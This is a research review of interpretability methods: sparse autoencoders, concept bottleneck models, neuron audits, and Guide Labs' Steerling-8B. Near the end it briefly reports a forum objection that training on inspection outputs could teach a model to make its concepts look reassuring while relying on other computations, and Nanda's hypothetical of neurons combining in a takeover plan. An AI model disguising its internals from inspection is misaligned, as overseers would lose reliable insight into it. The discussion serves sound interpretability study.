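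Without special training, correcting every concept raised the average loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's intervention loss, correcting every concept lowered it by 0.0019. But 91 percent of the orders in which concepts were corrected still included at least one point where the model performed worse than with no corrections.

Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty for every correction that raises the loss. If the loss goes from 0.9 to 0.7, then to 0.8 and then to 0.5, the intervention loss counts only the final 0.5, while the new penalty counts the rise from 0.7 to 0.8. With both terms, the share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51 percent, and the worst average rise fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78 percent throughout, but concept scores were slightly less accurate than with neither term.

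Both kinds of harm were greater with less complete lists, which are also the ones that make leakage useful, but the harms were small. A path counts as harmful if the loss rises at all, so the 91 percent measures how common such rises were but gives little information about how many answers went wrong. The corrections were also made in random order. A birder would start with the attributes that look wrong or uncertain, and could make harmful corrections more or less often.

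## Whether discovered concepts are the model's own, 2024–2026

Researchers can check a bottleneck's score for "striped" against labels that record which birds have stripes. They can't check a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) features this way, because it finds them without labels. But if the features belong to the network and are not by-products of the method, a second SAE trained on the same network should find the same ones.

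### Training the same autoencoder twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and both learned from the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the initial weights, differed.

Features come in no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose feature 1 in the first SAE has a similarity of 0.9 to feature A in the second and 0.8 to feature B, while feature 2 has a similarity of 0.85 to A and 0.1 to B. Both are closest to A, but only one can be paired with it. The algorithm pairs 1 with B and 2 with A, because the total is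 1.65, compared with 1.0 for the alternative.

They paired the features twice, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent.

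Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The unshared features tended to be harder to describe, but some were clear. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a nearly unrelated direction (a similarity of 0.10) and responded to stray characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no such concept.

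The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with the older sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found that over 90 percent of features recurred in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older design. The 30 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to all SAEs, but it is still a problem because researchers most want large dictionaries for large models, where the overlap was lowest.

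Some apparent agreement between SAEs may also come from a shared seed. Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its widely used public collection. Paulo and Belrose learned this from the team and warn that it probably affects a study that found matching features in neighbouring layers. Training on more data may not do much to make SAEs learn the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that two SAEs can behave alike without having the same features.

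### Features that split, merge and bend

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger SAE may replace one feature with several narrower ones, as when one feature for base64 code became three. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, which broke them down into more specific parts. Even the features of a good SAE are therefore not the smallest units.

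A general feature can also fail to activate on some inputs that fit its description, which researchers call absorption. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words starting with the letter L that is inactive on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature is active there. The sparsity penalty encourages this because, if the "lion" direction already includes a bit of "starts with L", the SAE can reconstruct the activation with one active feature instead of two. A person who read the description "words starting with L" would wrongly expect the feature to be active on the words that have their own features. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences between seeds, because overlap between seeds rose with longer training and fell when more features were active at once, the opposite of what absorption would predict.

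Another possible cause is that some concepts may not be straight directions. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so that Sunday is next to Monday. An SAE has to cover the circle with straight directions, and different sets of directions may do this about equally well. One run might learn directions for Monday, Wednesday and Friday and represent Tuesday as a mixture of Monday and Wednesday, while another might learn Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different seeds may lead SAEs to approximate the same curved structure with different straight directions. Both dictionaries would then be usable, but neither would show that the concept is a circle.

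### When the data cannot decide

Even perfect training might not give a unique set of concepts. Potts, a co-author of the AxBench benchmark for SAEs, explains why in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his notes to a song about the field. The usual sparsity penalty adds up the strengths of the features, so a concept with strength 1 on one feature gets the same penalty as one with strength 0.5 on each of two features that point the same way. The reconstruction is also identical, so the loss is the same for one concept as for two.

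Statisticians call a set of concepts identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions leave only one possibility, apart from trivial changes such as renaming the concepts. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) show how badly identifiability can fail, using an example that can be worked out by hand. The version below uses their numbers with invented concept names.

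Suppose a network has a single unit that is off for half of all pictures and on for the other half. One account of it uses the concepts "grass" and "stripes":

- Three quarters of the pictures show grass, which leaves the unit off two thirds of the time and turns it on one third of the time.
- The other quarter show stripes, which always turn the unit on.

The unit is then off for 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the pictures and on for 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/2, as required. A rival account uses "water" and "wheels", each in half of the pictures. Water always leaves the unit off and wheels always turn it on, so the unit is again off for half of the pictures and on for the other half.

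The unit's values fit both accounts equally well, no matter how many pictures someone collects. But when the unit is on, the picture is equally likely to show grass or stripes under the grass-and-stripes account, and certain to show wheels under the rival account.

To rule out such cases, a method has to make assumptions about the concepts, about how they produce activations, or both. Squires and Ravikumar prove a general theorem for checking whether those assumptions are strong enough. Some transformations turn one set of concepts into another without changing the data. The concepts are identifiable if only trivial transformations of this kind keep both the distribution of concepts and the link between concepts and activations within what the assumptions allow. The theorem also requires every candidate model to share the same source of noise, which excludes pairs like the one above.

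A two-dimensional example shows how sparsity helps identify concept directions. Suppose that an activation has two numbers, each the strength of one concept. If both strengths follow independent normal distributions with the same spread, the activations form a round cloud when plotted. The cloud looks the same after any rotation, so every pair of perpendicular directions fits it equally well. If each concept is usually absent, however, most of the points fall on two lines that cross at the centre, and these lines are the directions of the two concepts. Rotating the directions away from the lines would give concepts that are usually present together, contradicting the assumption of sparsity.

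This is the best theoretical argument for SAEs, but it holds only if the concepts are sparse in the way the method assumes. Potts thinks real networks are unlikely to meet the conditions for a unique answer. The theorem also assumes complete knowledge of the data's distribution, whereas Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to training. The SAE's loss has many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. Better training could solve that problem, and longer training did increase the overlap, which suggests that it would help somewhat. But if two accounts fit equally well, better training could not show which is correct.

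### SAEs against simple methods

A dictionary that is not unique may still be useful. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features were good for detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. They used two versions of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, and SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each of two layers in each model, they took 500 concepts from existing automatic labels of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

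For the simpler methods, another language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The test passages included deliberately misleading ones. For a concept about bridges, one might be about the card game bridge.

The simplest competing method, difference in means, finds a concept direction without training by taking the average activation for texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it. A new method, ReFT-r1, trains one direction to both detect and steer. Wu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the models and simply asking for the concept in the prompt. Their fine-tuning methods included LoRA, a common technique that trains a small number of additional weights.

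They measured detection by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
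|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated the training examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAEs evidently did have features that tracked most of the concepts, but the automatic labels were inaccurate or attached to the wrong features. The improvement is less impressive because a classifier that only counted words did about as well (last row), so the detection test cannot have required much understanding.

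The linear classifier was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for making the model produce one. A direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it does not necessarily make the model write about that concept. This is a concern for concept research generally, including TCAV, which gets its concept directions from linear classifiers.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results on SAEs in March 2025. In its tests, linear classifiers trained directly on activations recognised harmful requests better than classifiers trained on SAE features, and the team made SAEs a lower priority. Potts writes that between May 2024 and March 2025 people often treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing. He is an author of AxBench and so not neutral, but he criticises both the early enthusiasm for SAEs and the sudden rejection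 that followed. In his view, people gave little weight to critical evaluations until insiders began to agree with them. He also writes that Anthropic seemed to move on from SAEs that month, to related sparse methods called transcoders and crosscoders.

Closer inspection had also weakened confidence in how features were interpreted. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that a feature researchers had understood as "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

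### The reply to AxBench

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, which replaced the automatic labels with ones written by people. The paper used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball".

For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they treated the feature as predicting the tag, and they compared these predictions with the tags people had chosen. They considered only tags with at least 50 posts, dropped features with little direct effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. Then they steered the larger Gemma model with each feature at 20 strengths and chose the best strength for each.

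On several of the forums, the SAE features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting remained better overall, but the features nearly matched it on the part of the score that measures only whether the concept appears. The claim in the full title that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines" is true for difference in means, but it is stronger than the claim in the abstract that they come "close to on par" with LoRA.

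The comparison with LoRA is also biased toward the SAEs. The LoRA score comes from AxBench and its original concepts. Prompting scored higher when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to the simpler Stack Exchange topics, so LoRA might have too if they had rerun it on those topics. They also picked the features that best matched some tag, out of about 131,000 per layer, while AxBench tested steering toward particular concepts. Their result shows that some SAE features are good for steering, but an SAE may not have such a feature for the particular concept someone needs.

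It is not entirely clear what made the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept. Better labels and better selection are therefore more likely explanations than a change in steering strength. Selection mattered by itself, since the chosen features steered better than random ones even with their old automatic labels.

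Jørgensen and Hansen's most interesting result for interpretability was that steering hardly got worse when they stopped checking whether a feature affected the output. They then chose features only by when they were active, yet activating those features still tended to make the model write about the topic. Features that detected a concept therefore also tended to produce it, which was not true of AxBench's linear classifiers.

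Their steering method limits what can be concluded from this about the dictionary as a whole. At each step they add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the model loses nothing. This is sensible for testing one feature, but a dictionary could pass the test while missing much of what the model computes. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled form of damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

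A stricter test is to run the model with only the reconstructions in place of the original activations, as Bricken and colleagues did. Potts notes that SAEs cannot pass this test perfectly because sparsity forces them to leave out some information. Increasing sparsity tends to make features look clearer but makes the dictionary as a whole less faithful to the model.

### Dictionaries of random directions

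A feature that is easy to interpret may not reflect anything the network has learned. Researchers have trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and the features got automatic interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. One possible reason is that text has many sparse properties, and a random network preserves much of this structure. The SAE would then find concepts in the data, whether or not the network had learned to use them.

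Rocchi and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that could distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. They used a concept bottleneck model (CBM) as a partial answer key. An SAE should find many concepts that the CBM lacks, but it should also be able to express the CBM's concepts with a few of its own.

Their first measure, coverage, uses what they call a concept cone, the set of all vectors one can make by adding a dictionary's directions in nonnegative amounts. With the directions (2, 1) and (1, 3), the cone contains their sum, (3, 4), but not (1, 0), which would require 0.6 of the first and −0.2 of the second. Coverage measures how much of the CBM's directions the SAE's cone can reproduce, with a penalty for using many features at once. Another measure, R², is the share of the variation in the CBM's concept scores that a linear formula can predict from the strengths of the SAE's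 features.

Rocchi and colleagues computed both for trained SAEs and for SAEs with random weights, on activations from several image networks:

| Network and pictures | Coverage, trained SAE | Coverage, random SAE | R², trained SAE | R², random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
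| DINOv2, CUB | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Coverage gives the wrong result every time. Random directions are spread widely, so their cone can contain almost any vector. In a plane, for example, the cone of three directions 120 degrees apart is the whole plane, whatever the directions mean. Rocchi and colleagues expected this and recommend never using coverage alone.

R² clearly separates the two kinds of SAE on ImageNet. The gap is much smaller on CUB's bird pictures, where a random SAE still predicts 85 percent of the variation with ResNet-50. The same effect lets bottlenecks of random concepts classify well. A high R² shows that the information is present, but not that any single feature stands for a concept.

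More direct comparisons found little agreement between SAEs and CBMs. Rocchi and colleagues took the 20 most active SAE features for each picture, matched each to the CBM concept it most resembled, and compared these concepts with the CBM's own 20 most active. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained SAEs in their main comparison with random ones scored between 0.09 and 0.17, while the random SAEs scored between 0.04 and 0.09.

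The reference that Rocchi and colleagues mostly used, a jointly trained CBM, has faults of its own. Saralajew and colleagues found that on CUB such models largely recognise the species and report its usual attributes. An SAE could therefore agree with such a CBM by representing species instead of wings and throats. Rocchi and colleagues accept that human concepts are only a partial and biased reference. Their check is more useful for rejecting bad dictionaries than for confirming good ones.

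### Keeping directions close to the data

Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs in 2025 to make features more stable by restricting where their directions can lie. An ordinary SAE may place a direction anywhere in the activation space, including regions where no real input falls. In an archetypal SAE, each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

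If the only activations were (4, 0) and (0, 4), the restriction would allow the direction (3, 1), which is three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second. It would not allow (5, −1), which lies on the same line but not between the two points. Because fewer directions are allowed, the results of training runs from different seeds can differ less. The restriction also connects every direction to actual inputs, which a person can examine.

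Rocchi and colleagues found that archetypal SAEs matched the CBM's most active concepts on CUB slightly better than TopK SAEs did (0.099 against 0.093 with ResNet-50). On R² the two were practically equal, and the basic design with the older penalty did slightly better than both. The differences are small, and the comparison did not measure whether archetypal SAEs learn the same directions when trained with a new seed, as they are designed to. Paulo and Belrose had also found the basic design more stable than TopK.

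Rocchi and colleagues also looked for the best dictionary size. TopK SAEs gave the best balance with about twice as many features as the activation has dimensions. With more features than that, coverage stopped improving and the features resembled the CBM's concepts less and less. This result applies to finding concepts that people have already named, and is not evidence that a network has only that many concepts.

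Other researchers train one dictionary on several networks at once, reasoning that a direction useful for all of them is less likely to be an accident of one training run. But the experiments with random networks suggest that networks processing the same pictures may share a concept because it is in the pictures, even if some of the networks don't use it.

### The case for single neurons

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons in modern models have one main meaning and that the field had turned to dictionaries too soon. He had helped create the opposite impression of neurons. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he co-wrote an influential 2020 study of neurons in image models and then started OpenAI's project to describe neurons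 automatically.

In 2023 that project interpreted only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Cammarata has now returned to the model with newer AI tools. According to the Hindustan Times, he finds that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

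He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's meaning branches. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), quotes the example of a language neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found words containing "pr" in both.

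This theory differs from superposition, the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts because those concepts rarely occur together. If Cammarata is right, the neuron has a coherent meaning that people had failed to guess. He also reports a preliminary audit of a much larger model, Qwen3-32B. The audit counted "poles", apparently the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90 percent of poles had one main function, 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

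Other evidence supports the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons in language models are as sparse a set of features as those of SAEs, and used these neurons to trace computations. Potts suggests this is because many newer models have gated layers, in which one set of weights controls how much of each value passes through, much as in some SAEs. That cannot explain the result for GPT-2 XL, which is older than those layers.

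Some of the findings that had pushed researchers towards SAEs came from very small models. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with one layer of 512 neurons, and their rater could not interpret the typical neuron. Cammarata says larger models learn narrower neurons, so such a small model may have been a poor guide to larger ones.

A random sample of 500 is large enough, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but the jump from 1.7 to 70 percent still does not measure progress on one scale because the standard changed. The older project judged automatic descriptions, while the new audit tests whether a person with good tools can find a unifying idea. Mowshowitz makes the same objection to comparing 1.7 percent with the 90 percent for Qwen3-32B, which is also a different model.

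People who look for a unifying idea often find one, and "V shapes" is broad enough to fit many pictures. The dobermann and the snail are useful because they are inputs on which the neuron does not activate. In a fuller test, researchers would write down each description first, use it to predict the neuron's response to new inputs across its full range of activation strengths, and do the same for random directions. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the 70 percent reflects the neurons and how much reflects the ingenuity of the people and AI tools describing them. Goodfire had not yet published a companion paper with the technical details when the essay appeared.

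Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning.

He also doubts that knowing each neuron's main meaning would be enough to rule out dangerous behaviour. A neuron for pointed objects could play a part in a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's description would reveal this. A combination of neurons is a direction in the activation space, so researchers with a complete list of single-neuron meanings would still have to find the directions that matter.

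## Concepts inside language and image generators, 2023–2026

Nanda's doubts concern directions that researchers look for after training. Researchers can instead choose the concepts first and build them into the model, as in a concept bottleneck model (CBM). This is harder for a generator, which produces text or images, than for a classifier.

No short list of concepts is complete for all text or all images. A bird classifier chooses among 200 species, and 112 attributes are nearly enough to identify the right one, whereas a language model must choose each token from roughly 100,000, on any topic. If its bottleneck held only "astronomy" and "formal tone", both might apply to a sentence beginning "The Moon orbits", but they would not determine the next word. Similarly, "smiling" and "glasses" do not specify the hair, lighting or angle in a picture of a face.

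### A channel for everything else

Concept bottleneck generative models, which Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2024, are designed to work with an incomplete list of concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a bottleneck in which one part holds known, labelled concepts and an unsupervised part holds whatever else the output needs. This design is close to a hybrid CBM and has the same weakness. If the unsupervised part also carries information about the smile, setting "smiling" to zero may leave the smile in place.

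Ismail and colleagues therefore added an orthogonality loss, which pushes the known and unsupervised parts towards right angles. However, this loss can be zero even when the unsupervised part duplicates a known concept. For example, if the known part is (s, 0), where s is the strength of the smile, and the unsupervised part is (0, s), the two are at right angles for every picture, but the unsupervised part contains a complete copy of the smile.

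*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applied the same loss to protein-generating models, which treat proteins as text made of amino acids. Most proteins in the training data lacked values for most concepts, so the researchers filled the gaps with default values and ignored errors on them. They trained models with 24 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Changing a concept score shifted the intended property about three times as much as the comparison methods did, and the models predicted missing amino acids about as well as ordinary ones. Proteins suit the approach because software can calculate many of their properties, which makes labels easy to produce and results easy to check.

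*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) covers both text classification and generation. Earlier text bottleneck models had GPT-4 label the concepts in each text. Sun and colleagues did not query GPT-4 for each text, which let them train on datasets of over 500,000 texts. Their classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

Their generator also has an unsupervised part. During training, a small classifier learns to predict the known concepts from that part, and the generator learns to make those predictions fail. This addresses copied information more directly than an orthogonality loss does. But the concepts were few and broad, such as world, sport, business and technology for a collection of news stories, and a general-purpose language model would need a far longer list.

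### Labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs built such a list for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model it released in February 2026. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, so the results below are the developer's own.

The list came from the training text:

1. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, mostly of about 150 tokens each. This produced about 14 million different tags.
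2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. The team dropped about 17,000 groups as incoherent, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts, including about 80 for tone.
3. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to new passages and labelled the whole collection of about 1.5 trillion tokens.

To check the names, Madsen and colleagues showed people only the words that were unusually common in a concept's passages. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 percent of responses and found them incoherent in 17 percent. In blind ratings for 34 of the concepts, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, while names written by other participants scored 3.50.

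The labels on individual passages are rougher. On passages not used for training, a language model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. People rated similar samples about 0.4 points higher. Steerling therefore learned from labels that were usually relevant, but often only marginally.

### Three parts that add up

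Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring tokens hidden during training. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the positions within a block in any order. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because many concepts span several words.

The concept module sits between the model's last layer and its output. It splits the activation *h* into three vectors:

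h = known + unknown + residual

The known part is a sum of 33,732 learned concept directions, each weighted by its concept score. The unknown part is a similar sum over 101,196 unlabeled directions. The residual is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active for each token.

The step from the activation to a token's logit is linear, so the logit is the sum of the contributions from each part. Suppose that for the token "telescope" the known concepts contribute 1.2, the unknown ones 0.5 and the residual 0.1. The logit is then 1.8. Removing the known concepts leaves 0.6, so they account for two thirds of the logit.

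Guide Labs emphasises that this sum is exact, but it would be just as exact with random concept directions, because the residual is defined as the remainder. The answer of 0.6 assumes that the residual stays at 0.1. If the model recomputed the residual after the known part was removed, the residual would rise to 1.3 and the total would return to 1.8. Whether the concepts are meaningful, and whether they contribute most of the sum, depends on the training.

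### Training the model to use its concepts

Training minimises the sum of four losses:

- The *language loss* penalises wrong guesses for hidden tokens.
- The *concept loss* compares the concept scores with the passage's labels. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in the passage but not where, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once. If "astronomy" scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0 on three hidden tokens, that probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6.
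- The *reconstruction loss* trains the unknown part to reproduce what the correct known concepts leave over, which keeps the residual small.
- The *independence loss* penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts. It would catch the copied smile in (s, 0) and (0, s), because the two numbers rise and fall together. It could still miss a nonlinear copy, such as the square of s, the weakness that Mahinpei and colleagues had found in uncorrelated concept scores.

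Training also randomly suppresses some of the residual, so that the model cannot lean on it too heavily.

Early in training, the true labels replace the model's own concept scores. This resembles the independent training of the first CBMs and gives the scores less chance to pick up extra information. The share of true labels then falls to half, and reaches zero only in a final stage. In a trial with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, letting the share fall to zero early did not hurt language ability, but the tokens that each concept promotes fit its name less well. A language model rated this fit at about 2.6 out of 5 on average, instead of 3.7. The full Steerling model scored 3.77.

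Madsen and colleagues also report a concept loss of 0.002, but this figure means little by itself. Their labelling model assigned only about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each passage, so a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability, without reading the text, would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a more useful figure, an AUC of 0.962 for detecting known concepts in new text.

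### The cost in capability

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* calls interpretability a "fixed tax", a small penalty that does not grow with the model. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models of many sizes, with and without the concept module, using amounts of computation that varied about a thousandfold.

The models with concepts improved slightly faster as computation increased. Their loss scaled as computation to the power −0.070 for left-to-right models and −0.072 for diffusion models, compared with −0.060 and −0.053 without concepts. Madsen and colleagues do not take this as a real advantage, because the concept module holds back small models more than large ones. The concept list has the same length at every model size, so the module makes up about 89 percent of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 percent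 of Steerling.

That fading handicap could also hide a slowly growing performance penalty from using concepts. The experiments show no sign of such growth, but they do not rule it out. Steerling's loss was 2.72, a little worse than the 2.61 predicted from the smaller models. The clearest test would have been to train a second 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without concepts, but Guide Labs instead compared Steerling with other developers' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

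| Model | Average on 7 tests, base model | Average on 6 tests, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model's average is about 11 percent below the mean of its peers, which fits Guide Labs' description of "within approximately 10%", and almost 16 points below the best of them. After instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, the gap to the mean grows to about 26 percent. LLaDA, the other diffusion model, scores much higher in both columns.

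The table cannot show how much of the gap comes from the concepts. Steerling was trained with less computation than its peers, and its main training data contained little mathematics and computer code. Its developers also hid too many tokens late in that training, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell by about a quarter from its best, though a further round of training more than made up the loss. The peers are small models from 2023 to early 2025, so the comparison gives little idea of how much performance a leading model would lose today by adding a concept module.

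### How much passes through named concepts

In February, Guide Labs reported that over 84 percent of the contribution to each token came from the concept module. The figure for the later base model was 87.6 percent, and after instruction training it was 89.3 percent. Madsen and colleagues calculate this share as

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the "telescope" example, the share is 1.7 / 1.8, or 94 percent. It would also be 94 percent if the known concepts contributed 0.2 and the unknown ones 1.5, but the known concepts would then account for 11 percent of the score instead of 67. The published shares combine the two parts, so they do not measure how much of a prediction passes through concepts that had names from the start.

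Steerling-8B's unknown concepts are much like the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), in that someone has to work out afterwards what they mean. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50. According to the same article, methods applied after training cannot settle on a single set of concepts without strong assumptions. Fixing 33,732 directions in advance narrows the choice, but the ambiguity remains for the other 101,196.

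The residual is small but has some use. According to the February announcement, removing it from the finished model had little effect on several tests. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual, its accuracy at choosing plausible sentence endings fell from about 36 to 31 percent, so they kept the residual.

### Whether the model only looks interpretable

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to the whole approach. It compares the concept loss to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the output of the tools people use to inspect it. Such training may teach the model to make that output look reassuring while relying on other computations to produce its text. The concept scores could then match their labels without affecting what the model writes.

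The June 2026 version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* responds by distinguishing two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a concept. It is semantically faithful if the concept's name describes everything the concept encodes and if the concepts account for enough of the output. By this account, Steerling's explanations are causally faithful by design, because the concept contributions are part of the sum that produces the logit. An explanation would be semantically unfaithful if its "sports" score also encoded gender. The developers rely on the concept labels and the additional losses to prevent that.

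The concept part of the sum affects the output, so it cannot be a mere display, which answers the narrow form of the objection. This is weaker evidence that the concept scores mean what their labels say. Guide Labs' four main measures cover whether a score matches its label, how much the known and unknown parts overlap, how large the residual is, and which tokens the concept promotes, so none would reliably detect gender hidden in a "sports" score. A leakage test like those for image CBMs would be more relevant. Overlap between the known and unknown parts also increased after instruction training, with the independence loss rising from 1.546 to 2.863.

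Causal faithfulness also covers only the last step. The sum links concept scores to tokens but does not explain how 32 earlier layers produced those scores. The developers acknowledge this limit and do not claim to explain every neuron. The limit mattered when they first tried to steer the model.

### Steering Steerling

To steer Steerling towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's direction to the activations in several layers before the concept module. A language model then rates the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, much as in AxBench. The first tests, on 72 random concepts, were disappointing.

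| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering training, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before steering training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After steering training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt, but the writing was much worse. About a third of the concepts stayed inactive no matter how strongly the researchers steered. Training had not included added directions, and the model's layers did not respond to them as the concept module would. The exact sum at the end of the network did not make the concepts reliable controls in earlier layers.

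Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to added concepts, using about 400 million tokens with labels for individual words. Two more losses trained it to activate the added concept and to choose words typical of it. Steering improved to about the level prompting had reached before this training. The later model had also improved in other ways, and the results do not include a prompting test for it, so it is unclear whether steering now works as well as prompting.

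Suppressing a concept by subtracting its direction lowers the logits of the tokens it promotes but also raises the logits of those it opposes. When the researchers subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now lower only the logits of tokens that the concept promotes. This avoids the side effect, but it works partly as a list of discouraged words, and a model can still discuss publishing without using the obvious ones.

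### Concept directions for models already trained

Few people can train a language model from scratch, but researchers can learn a direction for each concept in an existing model, much as TCAV does, using contrasting prompts instead of pictures. One set of prompts might ask the model to answer as someone who is afraid of spiders, and the other might ask the same questions without that instruction. Researchers can then monitor a new text for the concept by taking the dot product of its activation with the direction, or steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it writes.

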